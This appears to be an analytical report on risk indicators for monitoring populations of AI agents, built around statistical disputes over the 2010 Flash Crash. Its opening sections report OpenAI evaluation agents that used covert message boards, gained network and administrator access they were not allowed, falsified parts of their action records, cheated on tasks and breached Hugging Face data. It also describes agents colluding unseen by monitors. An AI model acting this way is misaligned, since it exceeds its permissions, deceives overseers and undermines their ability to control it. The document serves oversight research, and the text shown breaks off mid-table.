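The claim about timing is plausible. If the breach began when the first data left Hugging Face, the monitor had until 04:38 on 10 July, almost 30 hours after the first message on the main board. The board attracted 76 agents in its first six hours, and the coordinator had been assigning work for most of a day by the time the data left. Although some agents falsified parts of their action records, they were unusually open in their reasoning, and a competent reader of that reasoning could have noticed them fairly easily.

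However, during the investigation OpenAI had specifically improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident, so the same incident is not a fair test of the monitor. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports how the version available in early July would have performed, so readers cannot judge from them whether extending the existing monitors to these evaluations would have been enough.

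OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the test. If there were 20,000 harmless agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, the security team would have received 200 false alarms, each about a transcript that might run to millions of tokens. The real warning might have been hard to pick out, especially since OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as common among current models.

This is OpenAI's own conclusion. METR and Redwood did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and they had not seen its report before publication. Their evidence supports part of the claim by confirming that the agents discussed their plans openly, but it does not confirm that the monitor would have raised an alarm when OpenAI believes it would. Neither account includes a comparison of the monitor's capability with the agents'. The test therefore gives good reason to run monitors on internal evaluations,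 but little evidence about whether a weaker monitor would be good enough.

### The warnings that people already had

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring systems were inadequate. That is a fair assessment of the monitoring in July, but OpenAI had received earlier warnings and failed to connect them.

Agents had been leaving messages in the package store since 12 May. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. This was close to the pattern that later led to the break-in. The team found it without population-wide monitoring, which might have caught the later activity in July.

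On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought the store down.

OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator access to the store, responders closed the route, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new board running the next day.

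The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. OpenAI acknowledges this, but its accounts do not fully explain why these leaders had not learned what staff saw in late May and on 27 June. One likely reason is that the warnings belonged to different specialisms. A network scan and a crashed service look like security problems, and the July responders treated the outage as a security problem by repairing the software. Someone who studied the agents' behaviour might have asked why they kept trying to communicate and whether they would find another way to do it.

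Faster detection would not have solved this. The agents took 54 hours to reach Hugging Face's data after their first message on the main board, but OpenAI had about six weeks to respond after the May sighting and two weeks after the June alert. An alarm from a chain-of-thought monitor on 9 July would have been at least the fourth warning. Whether it stopped the attack would have depended on who received it and whether they took it more seriously than the on-call staff took the June alert. OpenAI has since recognised this and now expects responders to pause activity after the most severe alerts unless they can rule out danger within 30 minutes.

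The behaviour extended beyond one faulty service. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another group of OpenAI agents that took over an outside website for the same purpose earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed that episode only after Reuters reported it. Repairing the package store could close one channel, but someone also had to recognise that the agents would look for others.

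## Choosing risk indicators for a population of agents

The number of connected agents was easy to interpret at OpenAI because it should have been zero. Most organisations that deploy groups of agents want them to communicate, so they can't treat every connection as a sign of danger. They need risk indicators that distinguish dangerous interaction from ordinary work, and to know which harmless changes would also affect each indicator.

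Which risk indicators to use depends on the harm. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that systemic risks always depend on the domain. In one of their scenarios, AI agents trade electricity in a smart grid. The agents might all trade in the same direction at once and make prices swing, or they might settle on high prices without agreeing to. The first problem would show up in the number of trades per minute, but the second might not. Other harms, such as growing social polarisation, build up too slowly to trigger any limit on sudden changes.

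One log can supply most of the data for the risk indicators. Each entry should record the time, the agent that acted, the model that agent runs on, the agent or file it acted on, the message that prompted the action, and any tool or agent it created. The log should also include reads and writes of shared files.

### Interaction rate and bursts

The simplest indicator is the number of messages or transactions per minute, which needs only timestamps. A sharp rise could mean that an error is cascading or that agents are flooding a service. It could also mean that someone launched more agents, so the operator should divide the count by the number of agents running. Scheduling can also cause spikes, since agents that all check their inboxes on the hour will produce hourly bursts even when nothing is wrong. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), which simulated email between language-model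 agents, reports that they responded unnaturally quickly and that prompting them all at the same intervals may inflate total activity.

A measure called the branching ratio, n, helps to show whether a population is merely busy or is generating its own activity. It comes from a statistical model called a Hawkes process, in which some events arrive from outside and every event temporarily raises the chance of more. The branching ratio is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. It also equals the share of all events that earlier events triggered. One outside event triggers n others on average, those trigger n² more, and so on, so the total including the first is

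1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n).

Each outside event therefore yields, on average, 2 events at n = 0.5 and 10 at n = 0.9. At n = 1 the formula no longer applies, because the average chain length is no longer finite. The same small rise in n has a larger effect near that limit. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 lengthens the average chain from 2 events to 2.2, but a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20.

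Two populations can have the same average event rate but very different branching ratios. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) simulated streams that averaged two events a second. Events arrived almost evenly when the branching ratio n was 0.3, but at 0.9 they came in bursts that reached 20 to 30 a second, separated by long gaps.

Operators can estimate n without knowing which event triggered which. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes a method that compares the variance of event counts with their mean. If events don't trigger one another, the two are equal, and triggering makes the variance larger. The estimate is

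n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

Suppose agents send an average of 20 messages per ten-minute window. A variance of 20 gives n = 0, a variance of 80 gives 0.5, and a variance of 2,000 gives 0.9. The window has to be long enough to include most of the replies that a message sets off. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026), which applied the method to business failures, therefore tried a range of window widths. It also adjusted for possible effects of the economic cycle, which could distort the estimate.

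Much of the evidence on how n behaves comes from financial markets. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) found that the rate of outside events in US markets followed a regular daily pattern, while n stayed roughly constant through the day. From 1998 to 2010, n rose, and growth in trading did not explain the rise. This makes n useful as an indicator, because it can provide information that the volume of activity does not.

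The result may depend on which events the operator counts. In electricity trading, *Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes* (2026) found that each purchase directly triggered 0.40 further purchases on average in the calmest conditions and 0.46 in the most stressed. Newly placed buy and sell orders instead triggered the most further orders of the same kind in normal conditions. A company with purchasing agents would similarly do better to measure quotes and payments separately.

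The main weakness of the branching ratio is that a shared outside cause can look like agents triggering one another. If a supplier's website fails, a hundred agents may retry at once without having influenced each other. *Fuji* (2026) fitted models of both explanations to 656 bursts of demand on a blockchain. The model in which outside events caused several independent bursts had an error score of 0.268, against 0.312 for the one in which bursts caused each other. The difference was too small to rule out that the bursts caused each other.

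Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, conclude that total activity alone cannot separate a shared cause from contagion between agents. More detailed data can help. *HawkesLLM* (2026), a simulation of text-writing agents, estimates how much each agent's activity raises each other agent's. But the email simulation worked well enough when each agent's past activity affected only its own future activity, so a burst in the total may just be many agents continuing their own work. Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying which agents can contact each other. An operator could briefly cut the links between two groups of agents and see whether their bursts still coincide. If they do, the bursts probably have a shared outside cause.

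### Concentration of resources or traffic

Concentration measures how much of an activity depends on a few agents, suppliers or models. The standard index is the sum of squared shares. If four agents use 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the computing power, it is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

Four equal shares would give 0.25, and one agent using everything would give 1.

The operator has to decide whose shares to measure. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a group of agents that monopolises resources and could then resist attempts to control it. Detecting such a group requires usage or spending records, added up by group. Nagaraj and Lee would measure concentration in the models, prompts and tools that agents share, because a fault in any of these can reach every agent that depends on it. The two approaches can give very different values. If the four agents above are separate products but the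 first three run on the same model, the index by model is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A large overnight job or the retirement of a supplier can raise concentration harmlessly, and an agent whose job is to coordinate others will always attract traffic. High concentration can also be normal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, received nearly half of all incoming interactions. An operator therefore needs to know the usual level before setting a limit.

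The index can look deceptively low in a large population. With 1,200 agents using equal shares, it is about 0.0008. If one agent then takes 10% of the total and the others split the rest equally, the index rises only to about 0.011. The largest single share shows the change much more clearly, so it makes sense to track both.

### The structure of the interaction graph

An interaction graph has a point for each agent and a link from each sender to its recipients. It can reveal a group that has begun to work together, even if the group is too small to noticeably change total traffic. Tomašev and colleagues want to find stable groups with heavy internal communication, which they call "intelligence cores", because these groups might develop abilities that their members lack. They would also look for circular transactions, a possible sign of collusion.

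Suppose six agents use 24 of the 30 possible one-way links between them, a density of 0.8. To see whether the cluster lasts, the operator can compare its members in two different weeks, dividing the number present in both weeks by the number present in at least one. If five of the six remain and one newcomer replaces the sixth, the result is 5/7, or 0.71. A dense cluster that keeps a score like this for several weeks deserves a closer look if nobody assigned its members to work together.

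*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) shows how loosely connected an agent network can be. Its 5,981 agents had 70,145 one-way reply links, about 0.2% of those possible. Only about 20% of the links were returned, compared with 30 to 70% in some human networks. The median agent had received replies from six others but had replied to only one. The Moltbook study that measured concentration also found fewer closed triangles, in which three agents are all linked to one another, than expected. A tight cluster with replies in both directions would stand out in such a network, but much less so in a company where agents work in teams.

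Standard software can do the searching. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) applied several common methods to Moltbook. One finds the largest group in which every agent has links to at least k other members. Another finds agents that connect otherwise separate parts of the network, because a compromised one could spread a problem from one part to another.

The most common innocent explanation for a new cluster is a new project, so the operator needs a list of which agents should be working together. Tracking identity is harder because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, agents may be deleted and restarted, copied, or replaced by proxies and sub-agents. A lasting cluster could then look like a series of short-lived ones unless the log records which agent each new agent came from.

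### Similar behaviour and collusion

Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, and agents that watch each other may copy the majority. The simplest measure of either is how often two randomly chosen agents make the same choice, which can be calculated by squaring the share of agents making each choice and adding the results. If 90% of agents choose supplier A and 10% choose B, two randomly chosen agents agree about 82% of the time. This could be because the agents share a flaw or because A is the better supplier. Comparing agents built on different models, given the same information, helps distinguish these explanations.

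Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) measured crowd-following directly by giving language models a trading task that financial professionals had done earlier. Each trader received a private signal and could see what others had done. The models followed their own signal 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders ignore their own information and copy earlier trades, made up 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'.

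That is reassuring, but the models' behaviour depended on their instructions. When told to maximise profit, they began to join profitable cascades, but they also joined more unprofitable ones. In another test, swapping the colours that marked good and bad news turned about a quarter of all decisions into outright errors, even though the stated probabilities hadn't changed. Operators should therefore measure agreement again whenever they change a prompt or how they present information.

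Nagaraj and Lee also explain why agreement on an ordinary day may be a poor guide to risk under stress. In their model, each agent passes on a fraction λ of the average behaviour of its peers, which multiplies the group's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under stress, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 2.5, even if every agent runs on a different model. No experiment has yet tested whether λ rises under stress. Still, agreement is easy to calculate separately for busy or disrupted periods.

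Agreement between agents can also stay constant while all of them change. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a test for such changes that needs only the agents' answers. They built 99 agents on one small language model, each imitating a member of the US Congress and drawing on that person's tweets. At each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, the agents could use only the tweets written by then. Every agent answered 100 public health questions, 25 times each. They converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and measured how far each agent had moved since the previous date. To see whether a move was larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the answers from the two dates and measured again.

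The largest shifts on public health clustered around the first two years of COVID-19, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between the size of a shift and its closeness to that period. The correlation was 0.34 for questions about general politics, which was not statistically significant, and 0.01 for questions about sweets. The test picked up a change on the topic where the researchers expected one, but it can't identify the cause. The agents also never interacted directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would detect influence spreading between agents.

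In simulations, the test also wrongly flagged 5 to 10% of unchanged agents, which would be 60 to 120 false alarms per check in a population of 1,200. A version that tests a whole group at once had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5% per group and needed much less computing, so operators should start with that version. Generating one date's answers on one topic took about three hours on a high-end processor, so the method can run periodically but not in real time.

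Collusion is harder to identify because agents can collude without exchanging messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Fish and colleagues (2024), in which language-model agents that set prices charged more than a competitive market would allow, without any instruction to collude. To detect this, an operator needs both the prices and an estimate of the competitive level, because rising costs could also push everyone's prices up. The interpretability paper's own method looks for signs of collusion in the models' internal activations, which companies that access a model through an API usually can't see.

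Two other projects show how to test a collusion monitor fairly. *Colosseum* (2026) studies agents that are supposed to cooperate on a shared task. It distinguishes the weight experimenters tell a coalition to put on a side goal from the weight the coalition's choices reveal, so it can also detect coalitions that nobody prompted. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) has groups of agents reach a joint decision while some of them secretly collude. The monitor isn't told how many are colluding, and it has no access to their instructions or private messages.

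That second test also includes honest groups that resemble colluding ones. In some, agents coordinate honestly through a private channel. In others, agents refuse an instruction to collude, openly state a preference, or face costs that push them all towards the same choice. A monitor that flags these groups has learned to recognise coordination or agreement in general rather than collusion specifically.

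Researchers also have to decide whether to count failed attempts. Suppose 100 groups try to collude and 40 succeed, and a monitor flags 36 of the successful groups and 12 of the 60 that failed. Its miss rate is 10% for successful groups but 52% for all groups that tried. An operator who wants early warning should use the second figure.

### Spread from agent to agent

Prompts and false claims can spread between agents like an infection. The key quantity is the average number of new agents each carrier passes the item to. If it is 1.5, one carrier leads to an average of about 58 carriers in the tenth generation (1.5¹⁰). If it is 0.9, that average is 0.35, so the item has probably died out by then.

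Measuring this requires a record of which agents received the item, who sent it to them, and whether they acted on it or sent it on. Agents reword what they pass along, so exact text matching will miss some copies. Matching by meaning will catch some unrelated messages. Approved policy changes and useful bug fixes also spread quickly, so the operator should keep a list of authorised announcements and examine most closely the instructions that began with another agent. The figure also falls when most agents already have the item, so a drop isn't always a good sign.

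A value of 1 matters because of a result from percolation theory, the study of how connected clusters form in a network. If the links along which the item would pass lead from each carrier to fewer than one new agent on average, they connect agents only in small clusters, and an outbreak stays within the cluster where it starts. Once the average exceeds one, many of these clusters join into one large cluster that covers a substantial share of the population. Adding a few links can therefore change the worst case from a handful of agents to hundreds.

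Nagaraj and Lee calculate the size of that cluster for a large network with random links. If R is the average number of onward transmissions, the share S of the population in the cluster solves S = 1 − e^(−RS). S is 31% at R = 1.2, 64% at 1.6 and 80% at 2. Dividing the population into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak at R = 2 to about 20% of all agents, if it started in only one group. These figures come from a model, not from real deployments. Moltbook, for instance, has hubs, which can let a few agents spread an item widely even when the average R looks safe.

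Their model also shows the danger of measuring only one route. Suppose a compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared credentials or software and persuades another 0.4 with plausible requests. Each figure is below 1, but their sum is 1.2, which is enough for a large outbreak. Adding them is right only if a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical compromise. Otherwise, the size of the outbreak depends on the larger figure, here 0.8, and it stays small. An operator may not know which case applies, so the sum is the safer figure to track.

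### New tools and sub-agents

An agent that creates other agents can enlarge the population faster than people can review it, and one that writes its own tools can gain abilities that nobody approved. Tomašev and colleagues would track how often agents do each. The data come from launch records, tool registries and permission changes. If 200 agents start 20 sub-agents in an hour while 10 others finish, the population grows by 5%, a rate that would double it in about 14 hours. A scheduled batch of work could cause the same growth, so the operator should check whether the new agents stop when the work ends.

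The number of tools an agent has is a limited indicator of risk, because one general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser, may give an agent more power than dozens of tools that each read a single database. General-purpose tools made up 14% of the 177,436 publicly available agent tools that Stein (2026) studied in *How are AI agents used?*, but 45% of downloads. Splitting one tool into five also raises the count without adding any ability. A better indicator gives more weight to tools that can take actions, reach the open internet or do something irreversible.

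Stein also reports that the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, servers whose tools can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578, and the share of new tool servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62%. These trends don't show what one company's agents are doing, but they suggest that its list of permitted tools will go out of date quickly. Stein expects this kind of public tracking to stop being useful if agents start building tools as they need them.

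### Sudden jumps in what the group can solve

The last family of indicators measures ability directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for sudden jumps in the problems that a group can solve, especially if the group is also gathering resources and coordinating more. To do this, an operator needs to test both the group and its best member working alone on a fixed set of tasks that the agents haven't seen.

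Suppose the best single agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and the group solves 45. If the group solves 52 the next week, the change is about one standard error and could easily be chance. A rise to 70 would be more than three and a half standard errors. If the best single agent still solves 40, the improvement probably comes from how the agents work together. If both scores rise, a model update or a larger computing budget is the more likely explanation.

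A jump can also mean that the answers leaked or that the agents found a way to cheat, as OpenAI's agents did. Either is also worth investigating, but for a different reason. Because ability may build up gradually, Tomašev and colleagues would watch the trend as well as the threshold. Testing a live group interrupts its work, but a copy in a test environment may lack the tools and contacts that made the group capable.

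### How three published lists compare

Of three published lists of indicators, only the one by Tomašev and colleagues touches on all seven families, and it concentrates on events inside a market of agents. The list by Nagaraj and Lee mostly describes how an organisation has set up its agents. Stein measures the tools available to agents everywhere and suggests four things that financial authorities could track.

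| Family | Tomašev and colleagues | Nagaraj and Lee | Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate and bursts | Rapid rise in transactions between agents | – | Agents' share of all transactions |
| Concentration | Resources held by one group | Shared models, prompts and tools | Activity in particular market segments or periods |
| Graph structure | Lasting clusters, circular transactions | How freely agents can prompt one another | – |
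| Similarity | Matching prices, abrupt changes in behaviour | – | Correlated actions |
| Spread | Flows of information | – | – |
| Tools and sub-agents | Rate of creation | Total reach of agents' permissions | Number, type and use of tools |
| Jumps in ability | Success on test tasks, hardest tasks solved | – | – |

The table omits Stein's fourth suggestion, early signs of stress in payment systems, because it measures the harm itself. Nagaraj and Lee also list the frequency of attacks, the number of steps agents take between human checks, the time since anyone last validated the model, and the capacity to contain harm. These change too slowly to be useful for triggering an automatic halt, but they affect how much damage a cascade could do, so an operator could reasonably set stricter limits when they worsen.

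Separate risk indicators, each with its own limit, are easier to check than a single combined score. Nagaraj and Lee would fit the weights of a combined score to records of past incidents, but they acknowledge that an organisation may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none. Until there are more failures to learn from, the weights would be guesses, and a fall in one indicator could hide a rise in another.

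### A minimum set

An organisation starting from nothing could begin with five indicators, all of which it can calculate from the same log:

| Indicator | Harm it may signal | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per running agent, and the branching ratio | An error or reaction feeding on itself | Scheduled work, an outage that affects everyone |
| Links between agents with no shared task | Unauthorised coordination | A new project missing from the list |
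| Largest share and sum of squared shares, by agent and by model | Takeover of resources, one fault hitting many agents | A large job, a change of supplier |
| New carriers per carrier for unapproved instructions | A malicious prompt or false claim spreading | A useful fix passed between agents |
| New agents and tools per hour, weighted by their permissions | Growth beyond what people have reviewed | A planned launch |

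The second is the best place to start, because its normal value is close to zero and it needs no statistical model. Tests of similarity and group ability take longer to run, so they suit weekly checks and major changes to models or prompts. For agents that set prices or trade, however, similarity is the most direct sign of the likely harm, so it should be monitored continuously.

### When agents belong to many companies

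Using these indicators as described requires access to the whole log. Reid and colleagues limited their 2025 analysis to agents under one organisation's control, and the indicators are much weaker outside that setting. Suppose ten companies run equal numbers of agents, which contact one another at random. Each company can see both ends of about 1% of all links, one end of another 18%, and neither end of the remaining 81%.

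A message that each carrier passes to an average of 1.5 new agents would then reach only 0.15 new agents per carrier within the same company. The message would appear to be dying out in each company while it spread through the whole population. Measures of concentration have the same problem. If two companies of equal size each rely on a single model, each has a concentration index of 1. Their combined index is 1 if they use the same model and 0.5 if they use different ones, and neither company can tell which from its own records.

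One company's data cannot fill these gaps. Public data cover more companies but in less detail. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of 19,388 tool servers, and a download does not show whether an agent used the tool or who the agent was dealing with. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent in their market to have a permanent identifier tied to a legal owner, which would help connect the logs, but only for agents inside the market.

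How much data companies would have to share depends on the indicator. Totals for each model would be enough to calculate concentration. Finding clusters or tracing a message would require identifiers that stay the same when agents and messages move between companies. Detecting price collusion would require the prices. Exchanging these directly could make it easier for competitors to collude, so a regulator or another independent body would have to hold the prices.

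## Checking whether an indicator gives warning in time

A risk indicator helps only if it changes early enough for someone to act. Populations of AI agents have so far produced few well-recorded disasters to test this on, but machines have traded with one another in financial markets for decades, and researchers have tested indicators against real crashes there. Two of those tests led to long disputes over choices that operators of AI agents also face, such as how much data to use for each estimate and what counts as an alarm.

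### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when investors were already worried about Greek debt, a large order set off automated trading in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of US shares. Their price fell sharply, and the fall spread to other markets, some of which dropped by as much as 60%. Prices recovered quickly after a short trading pause. According to *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, the E-mini's quoted price changed 194 times in one second at the peak, compared with an average of about 1.5 times a second in 2008.

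Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, note that the official timeline by the US regulators CFTC and SEC puts the start of the crash at 14:32 New York time. An indicator's value before 14:32 therefore matters far more for judging its use as a warning than its highest value of the day.

### VPIN and the minutes before the crash

VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", measures how one-sided trading has become. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, lose money when the people they trade with know something they don't. A long run of mostly buying or mostly selling suggests that this is happening. If the losses grow, market makers may withdraw, and each order then moves prices further.

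Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, calculate VPIN in four steps:

1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, each a fiftieth of an average day's trading. Buckets fill quickly on busy days and slowly on quiet ones.
2. Within each minute, estimate how much of the volume was buying. The share is Φ(ΔP/σ), where ΔP is the price change over the minute, σ is the usual size of such changes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
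3. For each bucket, take the difference between buying and selling, ignoring its sign.
4. Add up the differences for the last 50 buckets and divide by the total volume in them.

If the price doesn't change during a minute in which 1,000 contracts trade, the method counts 500 as bought and 500 as sold, an imbalance of zero. If the price rises by one σ, it counts about 840 as bought and 160 as sold, an imbalance of 0.68.

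Easley and his two colleagues report that VPIN passed its 90th percentile at least two hours before the crash. They propose that regulators use it to slow or halt trading in advance. Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification* quotes one of the three, López de Prado, telling the press that it would be "much more effective than a circuit breaker". Easley and his colleagues had applied for a patent on VPIN and declared a financial interest in it.

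Andersen and Bondarenko agree that VPIN was high before the crash but dispute that it was exceptional. An earlier article by Easley and colleagues said that VPIN had reached a record high by 14:30. Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated it with that article's method and found a value of about 0.53 at that time. VPIN had exceeded this on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month. It reached its record only after 15:00, when the crash was over. With the newer method described above, VPIN had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days, about one trading day in twelve. Some of those days were turbulent too, since VPIN was high throughout the 2008 financial crisis, but none had a flash crash.

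The numbers in the two accounts are compatible. By definition, a measure is above its 90th percentile a tenth of the time, so a reading at that level can be unusual for the day and still common over a year. Easley and colleagues calculated percentiles from their whole sample, which runs past the crash, whereas someone watching on 6 May could have used only earlier data. They report that the distribution of VPIN was nearly the same before and after the crash, so this is a smaller problem here than it could be for an indicator whose normal level changes.

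Andersen and Bondarenko's more serious objection is that VPIN rises when trading speeds up, whether or not trading becomes one-sided. The original method labelled all the volume in a minute as buying if the price had risen and as selling if it had fallen. In their example, a bucket of 1,000 contracts takes six minutes to fill and has an imbalance of zero. When the same trades arrive twice as fast, they fall into three minutes and the imbalance becomes 0.4. At four times the speed it is 0.6, and at six times, when all the trades fall into one minute, it is 1. Even if a coin toss decided whether each minute counted as buying or selling, the expected imbalance would rise from about 0.25 for a bucket spread over ten equally busy minutes to 0.5 for two and 1 for one. Around the Flash Crash, buckets filled in less than a minute.

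The newer method avoids part of this problem because a single minute can count as balanced if the price hasn't moved. But in Easley and colleagues' own data, the average imbalance rose from 0.25 to 0.52 as the number of time intervals in a bucket fell from 30 to one. The method also uses the size of price changes, so it partly measures volatility, and its ability to predict volatility is therefore less surprising.

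To find out whether VPIN adds anything, Andersen and Bondarenko compared how well several measures predicted the size of the next price move:

| Measure | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| VIX, an index of expected volatility taken from option prices | 21% |
| VPIN, newer method | 11% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 9% |
| Benchmark that uses only the speed of trading | 8% |
| VPIN, original method | 2% |

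The newer VPIN did slightly better than volume but only about half as well as an existing public index. In later work with a longer sample, a direct measure of recent volatility accounted for all of VPIN's predictive power.

In their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) object that their critics attacked a method they do not advocate and conclusions they did not draw. This objection somewhat weakens the results for the original method, but Andersen and Bondarenko also tested the newer one and reached similar conclusions. Easley and colleagues' stronger point is that they expect trouble when VPIN stays high long enough to drive market makers away, and never meant it to predict every price move. More than 84% of moves above 0.75% followed a VPIN in its top quarter. But an alarm set to catch those moves would have been on a quarter of the time, and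 most moves right after a high VPIN were small.

VPIN can also miss a crash with a different cause. Late in the evening on 8 June 2011, the price of natural gas futures fell 8.1% and recovered within seconds, while VPIN was fairly low. Market watchers blamed a typing error or a faulty trading program. Easley and colleagues regard the low reading as useful information about the cause, which is reasonable for a researcher, but an overseer relying on VPIN alone would have had no warning.

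A smaller disagreement is about how much it matters where the first bucket begins. Andersen and Bondarenko moved the starting point 400 times and found values from 0.52 to 0.56 just before the crash. Easley and colleagues tried 1,000 starting points, found an average standard deviation of 0.015, and considered the differences negligible. That is probably right for studying markets, but if a circuit breaker had a limit of 0.54, the starting point would have determined whether trading stopped.

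### The branching ratio and the choice of window

The second dispute concerns the branching ratio n, the average number of events that each event directly triggers. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette estimated n from changes in the E-mini's price. Their estimate was about 0.3 from 1998 to early 2000, reached 0.6 in 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. The rise coincided with the growth of automated trading.

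Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found a ratio close to 1, the limit at which activity can sustain itself, in every year from 1998 to 2011. If they were right, the ratio would be useless for tracking a growing danger, because it was already near its maximum throughout the period.

Most of the gap comes from the length of the windows and the assumed rate at which an event's influence fades. Filimonov and Sornette estimated n in windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed exponential fading, so an event's influence almost disappears after a short time. Hardiman and colleagues joined two months of trading hours into one series and let the influence fade much more slowly, so an event could still trigger others days later. To show that the first approach could mislead, they simulated a market with n fixed at 1 and made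 only the fastest reactions quicker over time, as they had become in the real market. They then analysed the simulation with 30-minute windows and exponential fading. The estimate came out below 1 and rose steadily, much like the original result, because more of the reactions fell outside the window in the slower market of 1998 than in later years.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) answered with their own simulations in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They generated trading in which no event triggered any other, so the true ratio was zero, but let the number of events vary from day to day as it had in the real market. With the two-month method, the estimate stayed close to 1 for almost the whole 14 years, because the difference between busy and quiet days was counted as events triggering one another. In another simulation, they joined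 a period with a ratio of 0.5 to one with a ratio of 0.3, and the estimate for the combined period was 0.8. The standard check of how well the model fitted did not reveal the error.

Each side had shown that the other's method could produce its result even if the result were false. Later work favours a ratio below the limit of 1. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the rate of outside events change over time and strongly rejected a ratio of 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that the estimate depended little on the window when they made this correction. Without the correction, the error was small for windows of up to two hours but reached 0.3 for windows of several days. Sornette co-wrote both papers, so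 they are not independent confirmation, but the explanation fits the simulations. Hardiman and colleagues also accept that short-term triggering had increased.

The same error affects the simple estimate of n from the variance and mean of event counts. Suppose agents send an average of 10 messages per ten-second window in a quiet hour and 30 in a busy one, without triggering one another at all. Within each hour, the variance equals the mean. Over both hours together, the mean is 20, but the variance is 120, because the difference between the hours adds 100. The formula gives

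n ≈ 1 − √(20/120) = 0.59.

An operator would conclude that earlier messages had triggered more than half of the traffic, when they had triggered none of it. Calculating n separately for each hour avoids this error.

Inaccurate timestamps can cause a similar problem. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events that an exchange sent out in one-second bundles. When they spread each bundle over a millisecond, as if the timestamps were accurate to the millisecond, the estimated ratio was about 0.86 instead of zero. Agent logs that a server writes in batches could produce the same false signal.

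Whatever its true long-run level, the ratio n might still jump before a crash. The 2012 paper's evidence for this is a comparison of two days. On 27 April 2010, downgrades of Greek and Portuguese debt caused a fall of similar size to the Flash Crash, and n stayed within its normal range. On 6 May, the day of the Flash Crash, n rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. It had already passed its 95th percentile by 14:30, when the rate of trading still looked much as it had on 27 April. This suggests that n can be used to distinguish a reaction to news from activity that feeds on itself. But 14:30 was only two minutes before the official start of the crash. The estimates were also five minutes apart, about 80 in each trading day, so about four would pass the 95th percentile on an average day. Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement on the claim.

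### Four conditions for a useful warning

These disputes suggest four conditions that an indicator should meet before anyone relies on it.

To give warning in time, an indicator has to change before the harm begins, when calculated only from data available at that point. This rules out percentiles calculated from data that include the harm, and daily maximums that may have occurred after it began.

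The warning also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If a program recalculates an indicator every 10 minutes, an overseer needs 15 minutes to understand the alarm, and stopping the agents takes another 5, the indicator must pass its limit at least 30 minutes before the harm. A two-minute warning is enough for an automatic halt but too short for a person to respond.

An indicator has to do better than simple measures, such as the number of messages or agents. A complicated indicator that mostly tracks these counts costs more to run and is harder to explain to the person who receives the alarm.

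Finally, the indicator must raise few false alarms. The only way to check this is to run it with fixed settings over weeks or months in which nothing went wrong.

The number of connected agents in the OpenAI incident makes a useful comparison:

| Condition | VPIN, Flash Crash | Branching ratio, Flash Crash | Connected agents, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
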